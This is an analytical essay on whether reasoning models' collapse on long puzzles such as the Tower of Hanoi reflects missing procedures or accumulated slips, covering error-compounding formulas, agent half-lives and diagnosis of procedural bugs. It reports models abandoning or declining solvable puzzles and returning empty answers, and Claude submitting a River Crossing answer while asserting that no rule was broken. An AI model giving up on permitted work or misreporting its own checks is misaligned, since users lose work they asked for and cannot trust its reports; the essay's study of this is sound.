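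These are anecdotes, and Lawsen concludes too much from them. A model that writes "the pattern continues" may know the pattern or may be copying a phrase that people use when they abbreviate a long list. The average length of the working doesn't show which is true either, because a short working could end in a refusal, an abbreviated list or a full list with a mistake in it.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tried to classify each failure. They gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 2 to 8, 10 or 12 disks, 30 puzzles at each size. Another language model then searched the working for remarks that the full answer would be too long or impractical to write. The researchers counted a failure as abandoned if the model gave up and wrote that it lacked room, and as a failure of capability if it attempted the puzzle and got it wrong. They call the first kind "context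 anxiety", though their method cannot detect whether a model feels anxious.

The table below compares the shares of abandoned failures with the output limits. It also gives the estimated length of a twelve-disk answer, using the researchers' figures of 25 tokens a move for the Claude models and 13 for the others. These estimates are higher than Lawsen's 10 because each move had to be written as a full sentence.

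| Model | Failures classed as abandoned | Output limit in tokens | Tokens for a twelve-disk answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 64,000 | about 102,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 60,000 | about 53,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 60,000 | about 53,000 |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 128,000 | about 53,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 64,000 | about 102,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 65,536 | about 53,000 |

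The two models with the highest shares, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, were also the main reasoning models in the Apple study. So some of the failures on large puzzles in that study were quite likely abandoned attempts too. But the percentages can't be applied directly to Apple's results, because Igbinedion and colleagues used a different prompt and combined all sizes up to 12 disks. Both models refused nearly all of the hardest puzzles, which would raise the overall share even if they seldom gave up at seven or eight disks, where the collapse in Apple's study began.

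Igbinedion and colleagues state that every puzzle was well within the models' limits, but the table shows that, on their own figures, a twelve-disk answer was far too long for either Claude model. A Claude model that called the answer too long to write was therefore right. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking had room for the answer, but had fewer than 7,000 tokens left for any working that counted towards the limit.

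The sorting is rough. Three people labelled 50 of the workings by hand, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was only 0.48 among the three people and 0.42 between their consensus and the automatic labels. Judged against that consensus, the detector wrongly flagged 21.2% of the workings without such a remark and missed 20% of those with one. If those error rates held for every model, the detector would flag about a fifth of failures even for a model that never gave up. It flagged well under a fifth for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so either the error rates differ between models or the 50 workings were not typical.

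Searching for remarks about length can also miscount abandoned attempts. A model can remark on the length, write out all the moves anyway and make a mistake. It can also stop without explaining why, and Igbinedion and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such cases. The gap between 73% and 5% is probably too big to be explained by labelling errors, but smaller differences in the table could be. The accuracies in the paper's appendix are even less useful, because they include values such as 0.98, which no whole number of successes out of 30 can produce.

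Models released since early 2025 also give up, and on problems other than the Tower of Hanoi. Vira and Harris (2026), in *Spatial Competence Benchmark*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on spatial problems and had a language model sort the failures. All three models often declined a problem or returned an empty answer, GPT-5.2 most often. On one problem that required a network of triangles connecting a set of points, a model described the calculation as infeasible and returned no triangles.

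### Whether giving up is itself a failure

There is a good case that giving up doesn't show a missing ability. The economist Kevin Bryan, quoted in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, compares it to having five minutes for a problem that needs an hour with pen and paper, when a sensible person would approximate or use a rule of thumb. Bryan argues that reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs, teaches reasoning models to do the same. Lawsen likewise calls the shortened answers reasonable engineering decisions. If they are right, stopping at ten disks reflects a model's habits and is only weak evidence about whether it knows the procedure.

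The opposing argument is that the test was fair, because Apple asked for a complete list of moves and gave the models enough room to write it. A ten-disk answer takes up about a sixth of the limit, so a model that stops because it misjudges the answer as too long to fit has made a mistake. Judging how much work a problem needs, and then doing it, is arguably part of being able to solve long problems. Stopping may also be a symptom of a different failure, as with Ben at his first carry. The model may be losing track of the disks, even if it gives length as the reason for stopping.

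This is partly the earlier disagreement over whether the ability is knowing a procedure or carrying it out reliably, but the two answers also make different predictions. If a model gives up on puzzles it could have solved, getting it to continue should produce many more correct answers. If it tends to give up where it would have failed anyway, most of the abandoned attempts should turn into wrong answers.

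Igbinedion and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, on the working from correct solutions that contained no remarks about length. The training puzzles all had an even number of disks, and the test puzzles had three, five or seven. At seven disks, the rate of detected remarks fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but accuracy only rose from 3.3% to 6.7%. If the test used 30 puzzles, as the main experiment did at each size, that rise is one more puzzle solved. At five disks, the rate fell from 0.28 to 0.12 and accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%.

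At seven disks, the remarks became much rarer, but almost all the failures remained. This fits the view that the model had mostly been giving up on puzzles it would have got wrong anyway. However, this is a single small model, and a larger one might gain more from persisting.

The researchers emphasise that the training transferred to another task, finding the shortest path through a grid. On the smallest grids, accuracy rose from 3.3% to 30%. Most of that gain seems to come from practising on correct solutions in general, because a comparison model trained on correct solutions, whether or not they contained remarks about length, reached 23.3%.

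Igbinedion and colleagues also found that accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower in attempts with remarks about length, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks. They take this as evidence that the worry causes the failure, but models might equally make more such remarks when an attempt is already going badly. They also found that models overestimated the length of their solutions by about 24% when the remarks were present and underestimated it by 19% when they weren't. However, they asked for these estimates after the model had finished, so the estimates can't show why it stopped.

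### Which of Apple's failures remain

Shojaee and colleagues have removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, both of which are worthless as evidence. The Tower of Hanoi results from about nine to 12 disks are still in the study, but they are weak evidence about whether the models knew the procedure, because the models may have abandoned the attempt in an unknown share of those failures. In the failed Blocks World problems, the models had room for an answer, but it is still somewhat unclear what the instructions asked for.

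The problems with seven and eight disks were a fairer test. Their answers fit easily within the output limit, and an illegal move around move 40 shows that the model was still writing out moves at that point. Some attempts may have stopped early, but the limit didn't force them to.

Of the failed problems, Checker Jumping with four checkers a side and River Crossing with three pairs are the fairest tests. Both can be solved, in 24 and 11 moves respectively, so a model has little reason to abbreviate the solutions. The printed prompts for both ask for a solution, not the shortest one. In River Crossing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically wrote only about four valid moves before breaking a rule, so it was attempting the puzzle and getting it wrong. An occasional slip could easily spoil a list of 255 moves, but it is a much less plausible explanation for repeated failure on a list of 11.

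## Working out the failure curve that slips alone would produce

A list of 255 moves gives a solver 255 chances to slip. To judge whether slips could account for a collapse, we can work out how often a solver with the right procedure and a small, fixed error rate would get the whole list right. Let $e$ be its *per-step error rate*, the chance that a given step goes wrong when all earlier steps were right. The solver gets one step right with probability $1-e$, two steps with probability $(1-e)^2$, and all $n$ steps with probability

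$$A = (1-e)^n.$$

If $e$ is 1%, the solver gets a 10-step list right about 90% of the time, a 100-step list 37% of the time, and a 500-step list less than 1% of the time, even though it is as accurate on the last step as on the first.

The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every step and every puzzle size, and that the solver never repairs a mistake. The second assumption is reasonable for the final list of moves, since Apple marked the whole answer wrong if it contained an illegal move. But a reasoning model can catch a mistake in its working before it writes the list, so $e$ covers only the mistakes that remain in the list.

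This formula explains a failure only if the error rate it requires is plausible. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, apply it to the same four puzzles as Apple, using small models they trained themselves. Their best model solved the one-disk Tower of Hanoi but none with two or more disks, which they attribute to compounding errors. But the two-disk puzzle takes only three moves. A model that got each move right 90% of the time would solve it 73% of the time, so compounding can't be the main reason.

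### Each extra disk roughly squares the accuracy

One more disk turns a Tower of Hanoi solution of $n$ moves into one of $2n+1$ moves. The accuracy therefore becomes

$$(1-e)^{2n+1} = (1-e)\,A^2 \approx A^2,$$

because $1-e$ is very close to 1. A solver with 90% accuracy at some size will have about 81% with one more disk, then 66%, 43%, 18% and 3%. Going the other way, we take square roots, so it had about 95% with one disk fewer and 97% with two fewer.

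Accuracy falls smoothly as the number of moves grows, with no sudden drop. When we plot it against the number of disks instead, it stays nearly level and then falls sharply. The error rate determines where this fall begins but not how long it lasts, since going from 90% to 10% always takes about four and a half disks.

A solver has to roughly halve its error rate per move to keep the same accuracy with one more disk. To succeed half the time, it needs an error rate of about 0.27% at eight disks, 0.14% at nine and 0.07% at ten. At twenty disks, it needs an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves. A model that cut its error rate tenfold would handle only about three more disks at the same accuracy, which could look like stagnation on a graph.

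Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a task a model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the model's success rate falls to $s$ after

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. For a 50% success rate, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. People usually take compounding errors as bad news for language models. Sinha and colleagues point out that the same arithmetic makes small gains in reliability very valuable once a model is already reliable.

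### DeepSeek-R1 at seven, eight and nine disks

DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts in the Apple study. If slips at a constant rate caused all the failures, then $(1-e)^{255} = 0.182$, which gives $e \approx 0.67\%$, or about one error in 150 moves. (If the model abandoned some of those attempts, the true slip rate was lower.)

With this rate fixed, the formula predicts accuracy at the other sizes. It should be about 43% at seven disks, which take 127 moves, and about 3% at nine disks, which take 511. The model solved no nine-disk puzzles, but a solver with a 3% success rate would fail all of 25 attempts about 43% of the time. So the sudden drop from 18.2% to zero is close to what we'd expect if the model kept making slips at the same low rate.

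The seven-disk prediction is a little low. Shojaee and colleagues write that the models' accuracy was over 50% on puzzles of roughly a hundred moves, and the seven-disk puzzle is the closest to that length. But the eight-disk figure is uncertain. No whole number of successes in 25 attempts gives 18.2%. The researchers discarded answers that didn't follow the requested format, and four successes in 22 remaining attempts would give 18.2%, as would two in 11. With four in 22, the true eight-disk accuracy could plausibly be from about 7% to 39%, which puts the seven-disk prediction between about a quarter and three-fifths. A constant slip rate is therefore compatible with these results, although so few attempts couldn't have ruled out much.

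Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking fits worse. It was nearly perfect at five disks, and Shojaee and colleagues describe a complete collapse from eight disks on. Even if we generously assume a 10% success rate at eight disks, a constant slip rate would give it only about 76% at five. That is well below its actual accuracy there, so its accuracy fell faster than it would under the squaring rule.

### Where the first wrong move comes

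A solver with a constant slip rate is equally likely to slip at move 20 whether the puzzle has eight disks or twelve. Its first error should come slightly later on a larger puzzle, because a smaller puzzle can end before a late slip would happen. At DeepSeek-R1's estimated rate, half of the failed attempts would go wrong by about move 79 with eight disks, and by about move 104 with ten or twelve.

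Shojaee and colleagues at Apple report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking typically made its first error around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten. With twelve disks, it failed before move 50. They take this as evidence that models apply what they have learned inconsistently across problem sizes.

Comparing ten disks with twelve is informative because both solutions begin with the same 1,023 moves. To move twelve disks, the standard recipe first moves eleven out of the way, which it starts by moving ten, so the twelve-disk solution begins with the entire ten-disk solution. If a model gets past move 100 with ten disks but makes a mistake before that point with twelve, it has failed at a move it has already shown it can make.

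Chance might still explain the difference between the two sizes. If the average first error comes at move 100 and the slip rate is constant, about 39% of attempts fail before move 50 and about 37% get past move 100. It would therefore be unremarkable for a single attempt at one size to fail before move 50 and a single attempt at the other to get past move 100. Averages over 25 attempts would differ this much only rarely, but the paper describes both what "typically" happens and what models "sometimes" do, so the comparison may not be between averages. The researchers also highlighted this pair after seeing results for many sizes and puzzles, which made a striking pair easier to find.

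A comparison between seven and eight disks is harder to explain by chance. The first 127 moves of the eight-disk solution are the seven-disk solution with two pegs swapped. If Claude solved over half of its seven-disk puzzles, as the researchers' general statement about the models suggests, it should have reached move 127 in over half of its eight-disk attempts. Instead, it typically failed by move 50. This comparison relies on rounded figures, but it agrees with Claude's steep fall in accuracy. The larger puzzle seems to have made Claude worse at the early moves too.

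This has several possible explanations. The models wrote out less of their working on the largest puzzles, so they may have checked each move less carefully. More disks also mean more positions to keep track of from the start. Both are performance limits. But a model that partly relied on remembered solutions would also do better at familiar sizes, and its ability would then be a patchwork. The first-error positions are evidence against a single slip rate for every size, but they don't establish which of these explanations is right.

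### Errors that don't need random sampling

Some critics suggested that the slips came from randomness in how the models choose tokens. Over hundreds of moves, a model would occasionally pick an unlikely token and ruin the answer. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token.

The model still collapsed at temperature zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, it failed from eight disks on, compared with nine when it sampled at random. On Blocks World, it collapsed at four blocks, whereas with random sampling it solved 44.1% of the four-block puzzles and didn't collapse until 30. The researchers concluded that random sampling wasn't the main cause of the collapse and had even delayed it on these two puzzles.

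The eight-disk result is weaker evidence than it seems. The study used one starting position for each number of disks, and a model at temperature zero should give practically the same answer every time, so repeating the test added little information. A model with an 18% success rate would get a single answer wrong 82% of the time. The Blocks World difference covers many more sizes and is harder to dismiss. Overall, the test is decent evidence that random token choice didn't cause the collapse.

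But slips don't have to come from random token choice. A pocket calculator that keeps only eight digits makes the same rounding errors every time you repeat a calculation, and in a long calculation they can build up until the result is wrong. A language model's internal calculations could go wrong in a similar way. Its most probable token would then be the wrong one, and at temperature zero the model would choose that token every time.

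### How small attention errors could add up

In *A model of errors in transformers*, the physicist Suvrat Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind turn this idea into a formula. It concerns attention, the operation that sets how much weight a language model gives each earlier token when predicting the next one. In long addition, each column needs only two digits and a carry, so the model should ignore everything else. They suggest that the model also gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, each of which adds a small error. Longer tasks contain more of these tokens.

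The model still has to output one particular token, so a small total error does no harm, just as a reading of 6.9 still rounds to 7. The answer goes wrong only when the total error crosses a threshold. This would explain why accuracy stays almost perfect on short tasks and falls quickly once tasks reach a certain length.

To get a formula, they take the largest error that arises while the model writes its answer and split it into $q$ independent parts, which correspond roughly to the different wrong tokens that might compete with the right one. Each part follows a bell curve whose width grows as $c^{\alpha}$, where $c$ is the length of the task. The answer is correct if the combined error stays below the threshold, which happens with probability

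$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\;\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\ \frac{q}{2rc^{2\alpha}}\right), \qquad \gamma(s,x)=\int_0^x t^{\,s-1}e^{-t}\,dt.$$

Here $\Gamma(s)$ is the same integral taken to infinity, and $r$ measures how noisy the model is. Raju and Netrapalli set $\alpha = 1$, which means the errors from different tokens tend to reinforce each other. That leaves two numbers, $r$ and $q$, to fit to the data.

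When $q = 2$, the formula reduces to

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where $e$ is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not the error rate. The table compares this curve, for $r = 0.0001$, with a constant slip rate that gives the same accuracy at 100 steps.

| Steps | Accumulating errors | Constant slip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | almost 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
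| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 800 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 1,600 | 0.4% | 0.06% |

Accumulating errors give a flatter plateau and a steeper fall, but then a longer tail. We can get the shape of the tail from the general formula. When $c$ is large, $x = q/(2rc^{2\alpha})$ is small, so $e^{-t}$ is close to 1 throughout the integral and $\gamma(s,x) \approx x^s/s$. With $s = q/2$, the accuracy falls in proportion to $(c^{-2\alpha})^{q/2} = c^{-\alpha q}$. For $q = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, doubling a very long task divides the accuracy by four, as the last rows of the table show. (The paper's main text prints an exponent twice as large, but the expansion in its appendix agrees with this one.)

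Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The tasks included reversing a list, several kinds of addition, multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi. They report that the constant-rate formula fits the data poorly, but don't print the comparison. Their own formula fitted the data well in most of the 24 combinations of task and model, deviated systematically in some, and failed completely in one.

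For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first $c$ moves of a ten-disk solution. This varies the length of the answer without changing the size of the puzzle, which avoids the difficulty with Apple's first errors. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't help, and they gave the models a rule for working out each move. To find which disk to move at move 12, for example, you write 12 in binary as 1100. The last 1 is third from the right, so you move the third-smallest disk. Accuracy still collapsed, and the formula described the fall. With the fitted values, it gives an accuracy of about 60% after 34 moves for DeepSeek-R1, 62 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

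One result casts some doubt on Raju and Netrapalli's conclusion that reasoning did not fail here. Their fitted curve puts DeepSeek-R1's accuracy below 5% at 100 moves, whereas the models in the Apple study solved over half of the ordinary puzzles of about that length. Differences in the prompts and the extra work of looking up a shuffled label at every move could contribute to this gap. But a model that relied on having seen the usual version of the puzzle would also do much worse when the labels changed.

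The formula failed completely when Gemini 2.5 Pro added ordinary decimal numbers. The errors followed an erratic pattern, and Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. They tested this by giving it an explicit method that avoided the word "addition", and the results then fitted the formula. This is good evidence for their suspicion, and the case is the closest thing to a patchwork of methods in their data. However, the new fit gives $q$ as 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions of error.

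They also tested the proposed cause directly. If stray attention is the problem, labelling each digit with its place should help the model find the right one. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash treat the numbers as polynomials, with a power of $x$ marking each digit's position. In multiplication, its accuracy then fell to about 60% at 16 digits instead of roughly 7, and it did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary prompt. This supports their explanation more than another well-fitting curve would, though the new prompt changed the method of multiplication as well as the labels.

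Google develops two of the three models, and a Google award paid for the computing, as the paper discloses. A Google employee has some interest in attributing failures to noise rather than to missing reasoning. The data are public, so other researchers can check the fits.

### Error rates that rise during a task

Sinha and colleagues scored every step in their experiments, which gives a closer view of how errors develop. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of several common words. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add the word's number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

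All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without any written working, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had kept the total correct less than half the time by turn 15. A model with a steady 99% accuracy per turn would fall below 50% only at turn 69. Falling below 50% within 15 turns takes an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. These models started with a far lower error rate than that, so it rose as the task went on.

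Sinha and colleagues found two causes by rewriting the models' earlier answers. When they made all the earlier answers correct, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so the length of the text alone reduced accuracy. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further. They call this second effect *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when the text contains its earlier ones. Length barely affected the largest models, but self-conditioning still did. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no self-conditioning.

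Self-conditioning can't explain much of the Apple collapse. A model has no mistakes in its list of moves to imitate until it makes the first one, and the grader fails the answer at the first illegal move. Mistakes in the working before the list could still influence it, but the models that collapsed were reasoning models, the kind that seemed immune in this experiment. Text length matters more here because it can raise the error rate even when everything so far is correct.

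Suppose that the error rate rises in proportion to the number of moves already made. Doubling the length of the solution then multiplies the accumulated risk by four instead of two. Each extra disk raises the accuracy to the fourth power, so 90% becomes 66%, then 19%, then 0.1%. This drop is steep enough to match Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy. If it had 10% accuracy at eight disks, it would have about 97% at five, which counts as nearly perfect. A rising error rate can therefore match Claude's accuracy, but it would put the first errors at eight disks too late, typically around move 130 instead of move 40 or 50.

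Sinha and colleagues argue more generally that people have mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning. They think the models in the Apple study had the right plan, because the models followed it correctly for many steps. Their own experiment shows that a model can fail at a long task even when it is given all the information it needs. But the Apple models may not have had the full plan, since a model reproducing a partly memorized solution would also begin correctly.

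They also measured how many additions reasoning models could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If the error rate were constant, that would mean about one error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet. We can't apply these rates to the Tower of Hanoi, because each move there depends on the one before, while a list of numbers can be added in any order. But they show how much the slip rate varies between models that can do the task.

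### The half-life of an AI agent

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks such as programming over many steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need to do it. This chance is called the *hazard*. With a constant hazard, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it completes half of one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks.

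This model predicts that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half of the time, because $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR study whose data Ord used, found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long. So success falls off more gradually than a constant hazard predicts. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord has since concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on.

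Zhao shows that the success curve can't support that conclusion either. Suppose an agent has a constant 10% chance of failing per hour on half of its tasks and a constant 50% chance on the other half. It completes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. If we treat all the tasks as alike, the risk appears to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third. The risk is actually constant within each task, and it appears to fall because the longer tasks that the agent completes are more often the easy ones. Zhao proves that for the kind of curve METR fits, the data are always compatible with a risk that rises during each task.

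Repeated attempts at the same task show whether an agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks or spread across all of them. In METR's public data, Zhao found no evidence that the hazard declines within tasks. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested that it rises, but in the newer release this depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Both findings assume that a long task is like a short one continued for longer, which nobody can check using software projects that have little in common. Zhao suggests testing agents on tasks where a shorter task forms the opening part of a longer one. The Tower of Hanoi already has this property, and according to Apple's figures, Claude did worse on the same opening moves when they were part of a larger puzzle.

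### What a good fit proves

When a plausible slip rate reproduces a collapse, we don't need a missing ability to explain the curve. If a general mechanism with slips would produce that curve about as often as a patchwork would, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the collapse should hardly change our minds. This roughly describes DeepSeek-R1 on the Tower of Hanoi, but it doesn't quite fit Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose slip rate would have to depend on the size of the puzzle. The same slip rate also can't explain the models' failures on shorter puzzles, because a solver with DeepSeek-R1's rate on the Tower of Hanoi would complete an 11-move River Crossing solution about 93% of the time.

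A good fit also doesn't prove that slips were the cause. Raju and Netrapalli found that their data fit equally well whether they assumed that attention errors reinforce each other or that they are independent, although these are different accounts of what happens inside the model. A patchwork could produce almost any curve, so a close match to a formula with only two adjustable numbers is some evidence for slips. But this is evidence about how errors accumulate, and it tells us little about the procedure in which they occur.

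The faulty adder from earlier, for example, misses some of its carries but never slips. As the sums get longer, its accuracy falls along nearly the same curve as that of a competent adder who slips in 4.7% of columns. From the scores alone, we would conclude that it has a general method and occasionally slips. We would have to look at the sums themselves to see that every mistake begins at a column whose digits add up to nine.

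## Telling slips from a wrong or missing procedure

Two solvers with the same score can make quite different mistakes, so we have to look at their wrong answers. Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, did this for schoolchildren's arithmetic to explain why students make mistakes, not just to identify them. They argued that many children who get sums wrong are faithfully following a procedure with a small fault, called a *bug*. VanLehn, in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, describes bugs as small, local misconceptions and reports a surprisingly large variety of them in ordinary subtraction.

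A bug causes *systematic errors*, which recur in the same form because the procedure is wrong or missing. Suppose Ann and Ben do the same five subtractions twice. Ann knows how to borrow, but Ben doesn't, and in each column he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top.

| Problem | Correct answer | Ann, first try | Ann, second try | Ben, both tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 − 25 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
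| 52 − 17 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 45 |
| 83 − 46 | 37 | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| 71 − 38 | 33 | 43 | 33 | 47 |
| 304 − 128 | 176 | 176 | 176 | 224 |

On 71 − 38, Ann borrowed a ten for the units but forgot to take it away from the tens. The second time, she remembered to, but slipped on a different problem. Her errors varied, while Ben's were the same both times, so we can predict his errors on new problems. For 90 − 34, he will answer 64 instead of 56.

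Ben's correct answer is evidence too. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, includes an invented pupil with Ben's bug who does eight subtractions and gets right only the two that don't require borrowing. If the pupil had made careless errors on six problems at random, the chance of their being exactly the six that require borrowing would be about 1 in 28, and the errors would also have had to produce the same wrong digits as the bug. Trouble with zeros can't explain all the errors, because three of the wrong answers come from problems without a zero.

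Researchers used this approach on thousands of students' work and built a long catalogue of subtraction bugs. Brown and VanLehn call the catalogue ad hoc because they had described bugs in the most open-ended and powerful language they could find. With enough possible bugs, some combination will fit almost any set of wrong answers, so a diagnosis has to predict answers that the researcher hasn't seen. According to *MalruleLib* (2026), Brown and Burton used their diagnoses to predict future mistakes and generate diagnostic tests.

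A missing procedure can also produce errors that vary. In Brown and VanLehn's Repair Theory, a learner who reaches a step that the procedure doesn't cover improvises a way past it. Ben might write 5 for 2 − 7 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday, but on both days he would go wrong at exactly the columns that need borrowing. So we should check whether errors recur at the same kind of step, even if the answers differ.

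### Four checks on a model's errors

The first check is to run the model again and see whether the same error comes back. A systematic error should recur, while slips should occur in different places. The runs have to differ, or even a slip would come back. We can sample the model's tokens at random, or change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which the prompt lists the pegs.

Shojaee and colleagues had the data for this check, because their simulator recorded the position and type of each first error. But they report only the positions, and their graphs of the spread in positions combine all the puzzle sizes. The reasoning models' first errors were mostly more spread out than the ordinary models', though some of that spread may come from mixing small puzzles with large ones.

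We should also ask whether the error breaks a rule or only makes the solution less efficient. *A Framework for Cognitive Diagnosis* proposes viewing errors due to misconceptions as violations of a task's principles. In the Tower of Hanoi, an illegal move means that the model has lost track of the disks or isn't applying a rule, while a legal but unnecessary move only makes the solution longer.

This distinction is less useful in Checker Jumping, where checkers can't move backwards. With two checkers on each side, the board starts as `RR_BB`, and sliding a red one gives `R_RBB`. If the other red checker then slides, the board becomes `_RRBB` and no checker can move. The second slide makes the puzzle unsolvable, but because it is legal, the simulator would record the first error only at the next move, when the model writes something illegal.

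Errors can also depend on the type of step or the length of the task. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) looked at mistakes that small models made in four-digit multiplication. In some, a column added up to 9 or 10, and the model carried when it shouldn't have or failed to carry when it should. In others, the answer was off by a small amount or had a single wrong digit.

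Slips could also cause the carrying mistakes that look like a bug. If a model's internal estimate of a column's sum is slightly noisy, it will go wrong most often at the boundary between 9 and 10. But noise would produce the mistake only some of the times that kind of column came up, while a bug would produce it nearly every time. So errors concentrated in one type of step are better evidence of a bug when they also recur consistently.

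Finally, we can check whether the model does better on more familiar versions of a puzzle. A general mechanism for River Crossing should work equally well for actors and agents or any other pairs, as long as the model understands the rules, while a patchwork may work only for the version that appeared often in training.

### Failures that length can't explain

These checks matter most for the puzzles with short solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking typically made about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi before its first error, but only about four in the 11-move River Crossing.

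If half of the model's attempts had failed by those points, its error rate would be about 0.7% a move on the Tower of Hanoi and 16% on River Crossing. Anyone who attributes the failures to slips has to explain why the rate is more than twenty times as high on River Crossing. A model that solves the 24-move Checker Jumping puzzle less than one time in ten has an average error rate of more than 9% a move.

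Checker Jumping also has a short general method. With four checkers a side, the colours take turns, making runs of 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 moves. Neither colour ever has more than one legal move, so a solver who knows whose turn it is never has to choose. Because following this method takes little more than counting to four, repeated failure on the 24-move puzzle is fairly good evidence that the models weren't using it. They may have had no method, or they may have been searching for the moves and getting lost.

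### Scarce examples, harder choices or a misread rule

Shojaee and colleagues attribute the failures on River Crossing to the models having encountered few large versions of the puzzle. They support this mostly by ruling out another explanation, that River Crossing might be harder because it generally offers more choices at each step than the Tower of Hanoi. They argue that this comparison concerns how the puzzles grow and doesn't hold at the small sizes where the models fail. An 11-move crossing has a "vastly smaller" search space than a 255-move Tower of Hanoi.

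Counting the possible positions supports them. A river-crossing puzzle with six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, has $2^7 = 128$ positions, including illegal ones. A checker-jumping puzzle with four checkers a side and one empty space has 630. The Tower of Hanoi with eight disks on three pegs has $3^8 = 6{,}561$, but that number matters little to a solver who knows the procedure.

The choices in River Crossing are also harder to make, which the size of the search space doesn't capture. At the start, there are 21 ways to put one or two people in the boat, and nine are legal. If one pair crosses and the agent comes back, the next move has 15 possible boatloads, of which four are legal. Three of those lead to positions the solver could have reached on the first move, and only sending the two remaining actors across together leads to a new position. To find that move, the solver has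 to check the boat and both banks for every option, while a move in the Tower of Hanoi only requires comparing two disks.

Scarcity of examples is also a less plausible explanation than it first sounds. The three-pair puzzle is a classic when the pairs are couples rather than actors and agents, and it goes back to a medieval collection attributed to Alcuin of York. Utsho and colleagues call the rule by its traditional name, the jealous-husbands constraint. The version with actors and agents may still have been obscure. If Claude could solve the puzzle for husbands and wives but not for actors and agents, that would support the patchwork hypothesis.

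GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded on River Crossing in the 2026 study, but this doesn't settle whether earlier models failed because the puzzle was unfamiliar. The newer models may be better at planning, but the actors-and-agents version could also have entered their training text, because the Apple study had made it well known by then.

### How Claude misjudged a two-pair crossing

Alternatively, the models may have misread or misapplied the rule about who may be together. Shojaee and colleagues print an annotated example of Claude's work on River Crossing with only two pairs. The actors are a1 and a2, and their agents are A1 and A2.

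Claude correctly restated the rule that a1 can't be with A2 unless A1 is there too. It then rejected three workable openings. In one of them, a1 and A1 cross and A1 comes back, which leaves a2 on the left bank with both agents, but Claude wrote that a2 was with A1 and without A2. All three rejections fit a single bug, treating an actor as unsafe near another agent even when the actor's own agent is present.

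But Claude then returned to the same opening and accepted it. It next sent a2 and A2 across, which left a1 on the right with A2 but without A1. This time the violation was real, and Claude missed it. It wrote that no actor had ever been with another agent unless their own agent was present, and submitted the solution.

A stable bug would have led Claude to judge the same position the same way both times, so its working looks more like unreliable checking than consistent use of a wrong rule. Apple's printed prompt illustrates the answer format with a valid five-move solution to a two-pair puzzle. If Claude received that prompt, it could have copied the answer.

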